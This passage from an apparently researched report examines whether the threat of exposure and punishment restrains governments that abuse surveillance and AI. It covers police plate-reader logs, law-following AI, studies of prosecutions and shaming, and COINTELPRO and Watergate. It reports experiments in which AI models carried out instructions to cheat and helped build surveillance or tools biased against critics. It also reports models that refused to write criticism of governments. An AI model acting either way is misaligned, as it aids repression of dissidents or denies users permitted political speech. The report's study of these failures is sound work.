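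Flock Safety supplies cameras that read the number plates of passing cars, and American police forces can search the records nationwide. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analysed logs covering ten months of these searches. It found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had run hundreds of searches in connection with protests, and that some had targeted known activist groups. Some of the searches may have concerned real crimes, but the logs revealed the pattern without any officer having to report it.

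EFF's wider work on Flock prompted two members of Congress to open an investigation. The Illinois secretary of state began an audit after EFF showed that Flock had violated state privacy law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. EFF also joined a lawsuit against San Jose over warrantless searches.

The logs made discovery more likely, but there is less evidence that they deterred anyone. Officers ran the searches even though the system was recording them, so they may not have expected outsiders to read the logs, or may not have feared a penalty. In May 2026 EFF reported, based on an analysis of millions of searches, that police were using the network for much more than specific criminal investigations, and blamed the lack of a warrant requirement.

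### Proposals for AI in government

Forethought's 2026 proposals would let people outside the executive branch see how the US government uses AI. Agencies would have to keep comprehensive logs of that use as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that reviews foreign intelligence surveillance. The Government Accountability Office would gain the capacity to audit national security systems.

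Whistleblowers in national security would also find it easier to speak to Congress. This could matter a great deal when few people remain in an operation. If easier access raised each person's chance of reporting an abuse from 2 to 10 per cent, the chance of exposure for the five-person operation would rise from 10 to 41 per cent.

Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons and limiting how much force any one person can command. Such rules would restore some of the need for helpers. Reviewers would also have to look at activity over long periods, because misuse that looks innocent in one session may become apparent only over many, as Forethought observed in its report on coups.

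Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, so it has a regular chance to adopt such rules. Forethought also notes that the party opposed to the president may soon control Congress and would then have more reason to demand oversight. But the president could veto a bill, and outside monitoring is likely to be hardest in classified work, where the risk may be greatest. Forethought accepts that safeguards could slow the government's adoption of AI.

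### AI that puts the law above its user

Forethought also supports a proposal for law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal methods when carrying out lawful ones. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever the expected benefit to their boss exceeded the expected penalty. A henchman would in effect apply the deterrence inequality for its boss, but the threat of prison would not deter the henchman itself.

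Replacing an official with an AI agent can also leave the victim with nobody to sue. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, but an AI warden is not a "person" under that law, and the state itself may be immune.

Lawsuits and prosecutions are already a weak restraint on human officials, because of immunity, pardons and employers who pay the damages. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents even less. Supporters of law-following AI prefer the law to a developer's ethical code because legislatures enact it and courts can settle disputes about it. A company's code invites suspicion of political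 bias. In 2024, for example, critics said that Google's Gemini image generator reflected the liberal views of its staff.

The proposal depends on who decides what the law means. A US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject some of them. If the agents accepted every such interpretation, a president could authorise the search of a rival's files with a memo. The agents could instead predict how a court would rule, but many limits on the executive never come before a court, and the judges might support the abuse. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested having the AI predict what judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, thought this would be hard to define.

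Even an agent that interpreted the law perfectly would help with abuses that are legal. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a warning that an AI told to maximise profit legally would find loopholes that no human could understand or even notice. An official could ask an AI to find similar loopholes to use against a critic. Where criticising the government is a crime, a law-following system might refuse to help the critic but agree to help the police. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, therefore treat obedience to law as a minimum standard for good conduct and base its legitimacy on democratic lawmaking. They also point out that someone has to decide which country's law applies.

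*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects on technical grounds that trained models are not ordinary code and their behaviour does not reduce to fixed rules. An agent may also learn to pass tests of legal compliance without reliably obeying the law.

AI systems that obey the law too strictly could also do harm. Legislators never meant some rules to be strictly enforced, and the workshop discussed what might happen if AI agents applied them automatically and everywhere. Some participants also feared that placing legal duties on AI agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Filan noted that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson conceded that AI systems loyal to existing law might block some changes that later generations would welcome.

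O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that a single district judge could change how every law-following agent behaves. Human officials may hesitate or object when they receive a bad ruling, but a whole government of AI agents could act on it at once. The paper suggests giving such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country.

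## Cross-country studies of prosecutions and public shaming

If fear of punishment restrains rulers, governments should abuse fewer people where officials face trial or public criticism. Political scientists have tested this by comparing many countries over many years. Their data mostly predate modern AI and record violence rather than spying, but cover far more governments than case histories can.

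This section relies mainly on four studies. *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (Kim and Sikkink, 2010) examines trials of officials in countries that had recently changed regime. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) revisits the subject with more detailed data. *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons, 2016) studies the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) examines "naming and shaming", the public criticism of governments by campaigners, the press and the United Nations.

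| Study | Countries and years | Outcome | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Sikkink | 100 countries with a transition since 1974; data for 1980–2004 | Torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment, on one scale from 0 to 8 | Regression with controls, comparisons within each country, and a model that first predicts who prosecutes |
| Dancy and colleagues | 111 democratic transitions in 89 countries, 1970–2010 | The same four abuses and, separately, civil and political rights | Comparisons within each transition, after matching similar cases |
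| Jo and Simmons | 101 countries with a civil war since 1945; data for 1989–2011 | Number of civilians deliberately killed each year | Regression for counts, with controls and matching as a check |
| Hafner-Burton | 145 countries, 1975–2000 | The same four abuses and, separately, abuses of political rights from 0 to 6 | Regression on the previous year's criticism, with a check for how critics choose targets |

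### Trials of officials

Kim and Sikkink count a country as prosecuting in any year when an official faced arrest, detention or trial for a serious human rights violation. They do not require a conviction, because an official can lose money and prestige from a trial alone. Of the 100 countries, 48 had at least one such year.

In an earlier draft of the article, Sikkink and Kim (2009) estimate that a country's repression score falls by 0.16 points when it starts prosecuting and by about 0.32 points after five years. Twenty years of prosecutions eventually lower it by about 0.78 points. These are modest changes on a scale of 0 to 8. For comparison, Sikkink and Kim estimate that the largest possible effect of democracy is 1.12 points.

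The measure of prosecution is crude because it counts a year in which one prison guard stood trial the same as a year with hundreds of cases. Dancy and colleagues therefore counted individual trials and verdicts. In their estimates, ten prosecutions improve a country's score by about 0.3 points and ten guilty verdicts improve it by about 0.6, while a civil war worsens it by about 1.4. The larger effect of guilty verdicts fits the theory that the chance of punishment matters, although Kim and Sikkink's *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?* (2012) also found improvements after prosecutions without convictions. The improvement was clearest for torture.

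Sikkink and Kim found no sign that prosecutions during a civil war made repression worse, and Dancy and colleagues found no rise in mass killing the year after trials began. Critics had warned that trials would provoke officials who still commanded troops. Neither result rules out that a particular leader will cling to office to avoid prison. Sikkink and Kim accept that officers who have already committed abuses may threaten a coup to prevent trials, and they expect trials mainly to deter the next generation of officers and politicians.

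The results are less encouraging for political rivals. Dancy and colleagues also examined an index of civil and political rights, which covers freedom of speech, assembly, movement and religion, as well as workers' rights and elections. After they adjusted for other differences between countries, prosecutions had almost no effect on this index, and guilty verdicts had at most a weak positive effect.

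Amnesties did better, with each one raising the index by about 0.14 points on a scale of 0 to 8. Dancy and colleagues argue that a government that forgives its predecessors has less reason to fear a coup, and so less reason to ban parties or restrict protest. They had expected amnesties to increase violence by removing the fear of punishment, but found no significant increase.

### The International Criminal Court

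The International Criminal Court has no police force and depends on governments to arrest suspects. Even so, Jo and Simmons estimate that governments that joined the court killed about 53 civilians for every 100 that comparable governments outside it would have killed. Stronger domestic laws against the crimes the court prosecutes also reduced killing, by about 39 per cent for each step on a four-level scale.

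Governments also killed fewer civilians after the court became more active. One additional investigation a year, over three years, cut the expected number of deaths by about 43 per cent. This estimate calls for more caution than the one for membership because the count of court actions is the same for every country in a given year, which makes its effect hard to separate from anything else that was changing worldwide.

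The main weakness of the membership estimate is that governments choose whether to join, and one that already intends to stop killing civilians gives up little by joining. Jo and Simmons got similar results when they matched members with comparable non-members, but matching cannot account for a government's private intentions. The death counts come from media reports, and Jo and Simmons entered zero where the records gave no count, even in some cases where nobody could establish who did the killing.

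The results for rebel groups are much weaker. In a 2017 correction, Jo and Simmons reported that duplicate entries had affected their original analysis. Based on the corrected figures, rebels may kill more civilians after their country joins the court, and the evidence that the court's actions restrain them is only marginal. The error did not affect the results for governments.

Little of this applies directly to surveillance of rivals. The court ordinarily could not try an official for secretly reading a journalist's messages. It also lacks consistent support from the United States, China, Russia and India.

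### Former leaders and surveillance companies

Prosecutions of leaders have become more common. Sikkink and Kim cite a count of 43 prosecutions of heads of state for human rights abuses from 1990 to mid-2008. *Convicting Politicians for Corruption* reports a substantial increase since 2000 in corruption convictions of former heads of government. In October 2025 Nicolas Sarkozy became the first former president of a European Union country to serve time in prison.

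More convictions could mean that courts have become stronger, or that governments have become more willing to prosecute their predecessors for political advantage. A rise in the total fits either explanation. *Convicting Politicians for Corruption* itself criticises the methods common in this research.

Commenting on the Sarkozy case in *Prosecuting the powerful*, Gunitsky, Sinanoglu and Jafarov (2025) argue that trials of political leaders are healthy for democracies. But in López and Dancy's data, punishing leaders is associated with both more public mobilisation for democracy and more hostility to the political system. They find little effect on democratic institutions and conclude that the outcome depends mostly on how the public responds. Their evidence suggests that a conviction does not by itself create courts or committees that could stop the next leader from spying on an opponent.

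None of these studies tests sanctions against companies that sell surveillance tools. Hafner-Burton adjusts for economic sanctions against whole countries, but only to check that they do not explain the results for shaming. A government that loses one supplier to sanctions may be able to buy from another, a problem that does not arise with trials, so a study would have to track the company's customers as well as the company.

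### Naming and shaming

Hafner-Burton scores each country from 0 to 3 for each year, with one point for each type of critic that targeted it. The critics are Amnesty International, two news magazines (*Newsweek* and *The Economist*) and the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. The study compares these scores with the government's conduct a year later.

Criticism did not reduce violence. Each additional type of critic was followed by small increases of about 0.05 points in torture and 0.03 points in disappearances, both on scales of 0 to 2. The combined score for all four abuses did not change significantly. In some models, abuses of political rights fell as governments held elections or passed laws that widened participation.

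The evidence for that improvement is weaker than the study's conclusion implies. The basic estimates for political rights are not statistically significant. The estimated fall in abuses is larger in a model that accounts for how critics choose their targets, but it narrowly misses significance at the 5 per cent level. Five years after the criticism, violence was still higher and political rights abuses were somewhat lower. Neither difference was still statistically significant after ten years.

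Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for why a government might reduce one abuse while another continues or grows. The leader may be able to change a law but not control the police or armed groups. Or the leader may make a visible concession and use violence to cancel its effect. General Sani Abacha, Nigeria's military ruler in the 1990s, held local elections under international pressure while security forces terrorised citizens to keep them from voting. In Zimbabwe in 2008, Robert Mugabe held an election, but his supporters beat and tortured the opposition leader, Morgan Tsvangirai, who withdrew.

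Secret surveillance could serve the same purpose as Abacha's violence, with less risk of further criticism. A government might release a jailed opponent and then monitor everyone the opponent meets. Hafner-Burton's study cannot show how often this happens because it doesn't measure surveillance.

Later research has not settled whether shaming works. Snyder (2019), a critic of the strategy, finds that social science gives it "at best tenuous support". *For better or worse (2021)* reports that governments protected rights better after receiving both criticism and praise. It suggests that the combination helps policymakers understand how to meet their treaty obligations. If so, governments improved partly because they learned what to do, rather than out of fear.

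### Why the countries that prosecute are different

All these studies have a selection problem. A country that can put a police chief on trial probably has more independent courts than one that cannot, and those courts may restrain the police even without a trial.

Suppose half of all countries have strong courts and an average repression score of 3, while the rest have weak courts and an average of 5. If 80 per cent of the countries with strong courts and 20 per cent of those with weak courts hold trials, the countries with trials will average 3.4 and those without 4.6. Trials would appear to reduce repression by 1.2 points even if they had no effect.

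Sikkink and Kim's figures show how much such differences can matter. Countries with prosecutions score about 0.67 points lower on repression before any adjustment, but the adjusted effect after five years is about half that.

Selection can also hide a real benefit of prosecutions, because countries with many victims face more demand for trials, so those that prosecute most may have the worst records. Dancy and colleagues address this by comparing each country with itself over time and by matching countries with similar courts and past abuses. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter several times as much as the measured ones to explain away the effect of prosecutions. This strengthens the evidence, but a new government might replace its police commanders in the same year that it begins trials, and researchers could then attribute to the trials an improvement that the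 new commanders caused.

Studies of shaming can also miss cases where the threat of criticism was enough to change a government's behavior, because there is no criticism to count. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* gives the example of the Zapatista uprising in Mexico in 1994. The army had surrounded the rebels, but the government chose to negotiate because journalists and campaigners around the world were watching. A data set of public condemnations would leave out this success but include governments that ignored the same threat, making shaming look less effective than it is.

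### What the outcome measures leave out

None of the four studies measures surveillance. Three of them take their main repression scores from the Cingranelli-Richards database, whose coders rely on annual reports by the US State Department. Diplomats may find no evidence of a secret search of someone's messages, whereas torture and killing often leave witnesses, medical records or a missing person.

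Better accountability can make surveillance appear to increase. Suppose a government secretly searches the records of 100 opponents a year, and outsiders discover 5 per cent of the searches. New courts and a freer press then reduce the number to 60 but raise the share discovered to 20 per cent. The recorded total rises from 5 to 12, although the government is spying on fewer people.

The evidence applies best to surveillance that leads to violence or prison. If police use software to choose which organisers to detain, the detentions can affect the political imprisonment score. But that score is only one of four parts of the repression scale, and the total may improve entirely because torture declined. When Hafner-Burton looked at political imprisonment separately, she found weak evidence in one model that it rose after criticism.

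The studies of trials also support the narrower claim that a threat of punishment can influence the people who carry out abuses. The studies cover police officers and prison guards as well as former presidents, so the finding may extend to an analyst who searches a rival's files.

A 0.3-point improvement in a score for torture and killing gives no basis for predicting how many fewer people a government would watch. Kim and Sikkink's sample also leaves out long-established democracies and dictatorships that had not gone through a transition, so it provides little evidence about the United States or China. No study in the group covers a company that uses its own AI against a critic.

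### Where the effects are largest

Trials reduce repression most where prosecutors persist and courts convict. Trials abroad can add to the effect. Sikkink and Kim estimate that repression falls by a similar amount in a country with no trials of its own if at least four of its neighbours hold them, perhaps because officials see that they could be prosecuted too.

Trials also reduce repression more when combined with truth commissions, which are official inquiries that document past abuses but do not punish anyone. Sikkink and Kim estimate that a commission lowers the repression score by 0.43 points in the long run, and that a commission and a prosecution together lower it by 0.8. Since commissions lower repression without punishment, Sikkink and Kim conclude that fear of punishment explains only part of the effect. Publicity and a clearer idea of what society will tolerate may also restrain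 officials.

Domestic pressure matters too. Jo and Simmons estimate that each additional human rights organisation reduced deliberate killings by three to six a year among governments that had joined the International Criminal Court, but made almost no difference among those that had not. A shared legal standard may help local groups agree on what counts as a violation, as a written constitution does in Weingast's model.

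Outside pressure works better on governments that need something from the critic. Jo and Simmons found that, among members of the court, foreign aid was associated with larger reductions in killing, presumably because those governments had money to lose. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*, which uses data on more than 400 activities that human rights organisations aimed at governments, also links the success of criticism to the presence of domestic groups and pressure from other outsiders.

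The effect of shaming also depends on who does it. UChicago News' *When does shaming work* explains that governments have most influence over their allies but avoid criticising them to protect the relationship. They criticise adversaries more freely, although this seldom helps and often backfires. An intelligence agency that spies on the domestic opposition may therefore be most vulnerable to criticism from a foreign partner that shares information with it, but that partner has its own reasons to keep quiet.

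## Experiments on voters, human agents and AI models

Experiments can isolate the effect of a threatened penalty because researchers decide at random what each participant sees. Comparisons between countries cannot fully do this, since governments differ in many other ways. No experiment can put a real ruler under threat, but some test whether voters punish a politician who breaks democratic rules, and others whether people refuse dishonest instructions. Researchers have also asked AI models to help monitor or suppress political opponents, and counted how often the models refuse.

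### Voters who know about an abuse

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. Each person made 16 choices. The candidates varied randomly in party, policies, age, profession and other traits. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other party, ban certain political rallies, or prosecute journalists who accuse him of misconduct without revealing their sources.

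An undemocratic position cut a candidate's average vote by 11.7 points, from 50 to 38.3 per cent. However, the random assignment produced many candidates who would be unusual in real life, such as Democrats with very conservative policies. In pairings that resembled real elections, the loss was only 3.5 points. A loss of that size would defeat a candidate who expected 52 per cent of the vote in a two-way race, but not one who expected 60 per cent.

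Party loyalty explains much of the leniency. When a Democrat faced a Republican and neither took an undemocratic position, 63.1 per cent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8 per cent still did, so only about 13 per cent of those supporters defected. Among respondents who would have chosen the other party's candidate, 34 per cent changed their minds when that candidate took an undemocratic position. Democrats and Republicans showed this double standard about equally.

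Graham and Svolik explain the trade-off with a formula for how much a voter likes a candidate. With a single policy issue, it is

u = −a(x − y)² − dM

Here x is the policy the voter wants, y is the policy the candidate offers, and a is how much the voter cares about the issue. M is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 otherwise, and d is how much the voter cares about democracy.

Suppose a is 1, the voter's ideal policy is at 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the voter's own party offers 0.9. If the other party offers 0.7, its policy is worse for the voter by 0.08, so a voter with a d of 0.12 will desert an undemocratic candidate. If the other party offers 0.3, the difference grows to 0.48 and the same voter stays with the candidate. Graham and Svolik also estimate that voters penalise their own party's violations only about half as much. That would reduce this voter's d to about 0.06,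 so the voter would tolerate the violation even if the other party offered 0.7.

Respondents' choices fit the formula. When the two candidates' policies were equally attractive, 15.9 per cent of respondents abandoned the undemocratic candidate, and that share fell as the policies diverged.

Every respondent was told about the violation, and the vast majority had correctly rated such practices as undemocratic in a survey one to three weeks earlier. Most partisans stayed with their candidate anyway, apparently because they considered the alternative worse. In a primary, voters can choose another candidate from their own party, and respondents did punish violations somewhat more in such contests. But the voters who would punish a candidate most severely belong to the other party, and most states do not let them vote in that primary.

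The penalty also varied with the violation. Candidates who called for prosecuting critical journalists lost the most support, 16.1 points, while those who called for a ban on rallies lost 10.2. Respondents punished extramarital affairs and a conviction for underpaying taxes more severely than any of the undemocratic positions.

None of these positions involved spying, and several were only statements about what a governor should do. Respondents also read about them in neutral language, whereas in a real election a party spokesman might call the accusation a smear and an opponent might repeat it for weeks. Many voters might also never hear of a secret search. If only one in five heard of it, a loss of 3.5 points would shrink to 0.7.

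Graham and Svolik partly checked their findings against a real election, the 2017 special election in Montana for the US House of Representatives. On the eve of the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a *Guardian* reporter who had been asking about health care. Most Montana voters use absentee ballots and had already voted, so Graham and Svolik compared how absentee and election-day voters in each precinct had shifted since the 2016 election. Only politically moderate precincts punished Gianforte by voting across party lines, and he won by 50.2 per cent to 44.1. The comparison assumes that both groups would have shifted by similar amounts without the assault. Such a public act of violence should, if anything, have been easier for voters to punish than surveillance.

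Graham and Svolik note that Carey and colleagues reached a similar result in a 2018 experiment, in which voters punished undemocratic candidates but often cared more about party. These results suggest that politicians in competitive districts have some reason to fear exposure, and those in safe districts have much less.

### People and machines that receive dishonest instructions

Earlier calculations about the need for many helpers assumed that people sometimes refuse improper orders and that software usually does not. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions in 13 experiments.

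In most of the experiments, participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine report them, and the researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

| How the participant handled the reports | Share who were honest |
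|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get the machine to lie without spelling out the lie. A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate and found much the same pattern among those who did. An official might likewise hesitate to write "find a pretext to charge this senator" but be comfortable asking a system to rank the senator's records by legal risk. That comparison is speculative, since the participants were playing for cents and had no opponent to harm.

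Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for an AI model. People were not significantly more likely to ask the AI to cheat than to ask a human, but the human and AI agents responded differently. Another 975 people acted as human agents, and the researchers paid them to follow the instructions.

The researchers repeated the exercise with a tax game, in which participants earned money and then declared their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. The AI models carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die game and about 60 per cent in the tax game. The models also complied when given instructions that participants had written for humans, so the wording did not explain the gap.

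A leader who is refused can ask someone else. If each person has a 25 per cent chance of agreeing, the leader will need to ask four people on average, and the three who refuse will know what the leader wanted. If the chance is 40 per cent, the average is 2.5 people. An AI model that complies 95 per cent of the time will usually do the job at the first request, with no human witness.

The human agents' refusal rates may overstate how often government officials would refuse. Refusing lost the agents only a small payment, but it could end an intelligence analyst's career. An analyst may also believe that the target is guilty, whereas everyone in the die game could tell when a report was false. The experiments did not let anyone report the request to a journalist or a court.

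Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings would make the models refuse. The mildest warning said that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. Another said that misreporting in this task was dishonest, and the strongest forbade misreporting. The researchers put each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request.

Most of the warnings reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The outright ban at the end of the request worked best, but someone has to write a separate ban for each kind of misconduct and add it to every request. Someone in power who wants the misconduct has no reason to add a ban, and could remove one as the operator in Mali removed the warrant check.

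The tests used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old models. GPT-4, the oldest, responded to the warnings much more readily than the others, so newer models were not always better at refusing. Cheating at dice is also less obviously wrong than persecuting a dissident, and developers have trained their models against some political abuses.

### Asking models to help against political opponents

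In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five newer models on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarian governments. The scenarios included requests to build systems for mass surveillance and repression, spread strategic disinformation and use customer data to find a company's critics. Other AI models scored each response from 1 to 5, and Hall counted 4 or more as resistance.

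Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 about half and DeepSeek V3.2 a little over a fifth. For instance, GPT-5.4 refused to build a facial recognition system to identify protest organisers, while DeepSeek designed a scoring scheme that penalised citizens for joining unauthorised protests. All five models resisted less when a request did not openly state its political purpose, and in the hardest scenarios they complied almost every time.

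*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) found a less favourable result even for requests in plain language, with the free public version of ChatGPT giving substantive help with 33 of 55 surveillance requests. This does not necessarily contradict Hall's result. Hussain's list included requests that could come from an ordinary engineer, such as one for a facial recognition system with many cameras, and a refusal rate depends heavily on how many such requests a test contains. The requests were not a representative sample of what people ask, and OpenAI does not disclose which model version the public site was using.

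In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) tested 17 models from eight providers on requests based on real propaganda campaigns by authoritarian states. Most models helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claim more harmful. The campaigns targeted public opinion in other countries, so the results are more relevant to the harassment of exiles than to surveillance at home.

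A high average refusal rate may not protect a rival, because an abuser needs only one capable model that will comply. The campaign against Takaichi, for example, apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. Refusals can still make abuse harder if the model that complies is much weaker, or if the developer notices the attempt and bans the account. None of these tests measured either effect.

Models can also fail a government's critics by refusing to help them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the study asked ten models seven questions, including requests for critical pamphlets and reasons to join a protest. A model could therefore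 pass a test of whether it refuses to assist repression and still refuse to write a leaflet for the government's critics.

People disagree about whether models should refuse more often. Hall sets out the objection that a request to "streamline content moderation" could come from a well-run public agency or from a censor, and the model often cannot distinguish the two. A model that refused both would be useless for much legitimate work. There is also a democratic objection, since a private company would be deciding which orders from an elected government its software may carry out. Hall thinks models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, while laws, contracts and public institutions settle what should follow.

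### Rules that developers write for their models

Hall wanted to know whether models follow their developers' published principles. One of the most detailed sets is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models. In it, Anthropic applies the many-hands argument to Claude and instructs the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

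Its examples of illegitimate conduct include surveilling or persecuting political dissidents and journalists, ignoring court rulings and building hidden loyalties into AI systems. Most of these are matters for judgement, however. The absolute prohibition, which no instruction can override, covers only attempts to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control", so searching one journalist's records would fall far short of it.

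For lesser cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether the person is using a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can check the person's power, and whether the action is open or concealed. Similar questions help distinguish abusive investigations from legitimate ones, but they are hard for a model to answer. Claude usually cannot verify who is making a request. A detective with a warrant and an official with a grudge could type the same words, and both could have reason to keep the work secret.

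The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-use models. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, which could matter a great deal for government customers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls the constitution the most sophisticated corporate document of its kind, but objects that it does not govern the model the company supplies to the military.

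The article also argues that the constitution does not constrain Anthropic. A rule requiring Claude to refuse Anthropic's orders might stop an employee from using an ordinary copy of Claude to profile a critic, but it would not stop the company from training another model without the rule. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* reaches a similar conclusion, describing the constitution as a tool for shaping the model's behaviour that carries no legal liability. An essay in Lawfare likewise says the real power lies with the corporation that builds, configures and sells the model.

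Anthropic could also amend the rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution does not specify who must approve changes. He thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, because the text is still a draft on very hard questions and will need revision. But an executive who wanted to weaken the rule could use the same flexibility. Publication provides some protection, because outsiders can compare versions and ask why a passage has disappeared, but only if Anthropic publishes the version it uses.

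Training does not guarantee that a model will follow the rules either, as Anthropic acknowledges. In one of Hall's harder scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 worked on software that gave worse answers to users it classed as critics of the company. In another, a version of GPT-5.4 drafted guidelines that gave less weight to sources critical of OpenAI, although it warned that this might be viewpoint discrimination. Hall sent these requests as an outsider. A lab's leader could change the model itself, and Hall notes that no test of the public version would detect the change.

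## Case histories of exposure and punishment

Case histories can show what later happens to people who make improper requests, whereas experiments can show only how others respond to them. Three are useful here: the political spying exposed in the United States in the 1970s, the use of Predator spyware in Greece, and the use of Pegasus spyware in Poland. Spyware is not AI, since it breaks into a phone and copies the contents for people to read. But these cases have run long enough to judge, while most known political uses of AI are too recent for courts and voters to have dealt with them.

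| | United States, 1971–1981 | Greece, since 2022 | Poland, since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it came to light | Burglary of an FBI office, arrests at a party's headquarters, press reports | Checks of victims' phones, press reports | Checks of victims' phones |
| Who investigated | Congress, special prosecutors, journalists | Journalists, prosecutors, the Greek and European parliaments | Parliament and prosecutors, mostly after a change of government |
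| Who paid a price | Nixon lost office and his aides went to prison; two FBI officials paid fines | Two officials lost their posts; a court convicted four people tied to the supplier, who have appealed | Nine suspects, no reported conviction |
| Who has escaped | Nixon, through a pardon; the officials who ran COINTELPRO | Whoever ordered the spying | The former justice minister, now in the United States |
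| What changed | FBI guidelines, permanent oversight committees, a surveillance court | A ban on trade in spyware | A public record, but campaigners still want a new law |

### The United States, 1971–1981

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI, the US federal police and domestic intelligence agency, ran secret programmes called COINTELPRO to disrupt political groups, including communists, civil rights organisations, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people fired and spread false rumours that loyal members were informers. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. a tape of recordings from bugged hotel rooms, with a letter that he took as a suggestion to commit suicide. Senate investigators later counted 2,370 actions that FBI headquarters had approved.

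Outsiders exposed the programmes. In March 1971 eight activists, whom the FBI never caught, broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to newspapers and members of Congress. The attorney general, John Mitchell, asked editors not to publish, but *The Washington Post* did. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, ended COINTELPRO the next month because he feared further exposure. One stolen page carried the programme's name, and Carl Stern, a television reporter, had to sue the government to find out what it meant.

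This history counts against the many-hands argument. COINTELPRO ran for 15 years and involved agents in field offices across the country. If 200 agents had known about it at any one time, and each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking it each year, it would almost certainly have been exposed within a year or two. The real rate must have been far lower, presumably because the agents shared an outlook and feared Hoover.

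In the same period, two officials refused to help the White House use the tax service against its rivals. In June 1972 police arrested five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, and investigators traced them to President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign. That September John Dean, the White House counsel, gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of Democrats to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. A president with software that could open tax audits on instruction would not have needed either man. The tax service did not always refuse, however, and between 1969 and 1973 it built files on more than 11,000 people and groups for political reasons.

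Nixon lost the presidency because several institutions outside White House control acted in turn. A Senate committee learned that he had secretly taped conversations in the White House. When the special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, demanded the tapes, Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than do it, and the public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Nixon had to hand over the tapes, and he resigned in August. John Mitchell, a former attorney general, and two senior White House aides each spent about a year and a half in prison. President Gerald Ford pardoned Nixon a month after the resignation.

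Nixon's White House tapes gave outsiders a record that did not depend on anyone's memory or courage to come forward, but only because a court could order the president to hand them over. Access to an AI system's logs might provide a similar record.

In January 1975, after *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans in the United States, the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to examine the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee obtained the agencies' files, so it could document operations that no journalist had found. It reported abuses under presidents of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt to Nixon. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters and used them to build a computerised index of almost 1.5 million names.

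The committee could publish its findings but not punish anyone. Its work still led to lasting changes. Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines in 1976 that limited when the FBI could investigate political groups, and both houses of Congress created permanent intelligence committees. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get a special court's approval for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the country. The FBI's domestic security investigations fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by late 1976. This drop is unusually direct evidence that conduct changed, although Hoover's death and the end of the Vietnam War probably explain part of it.

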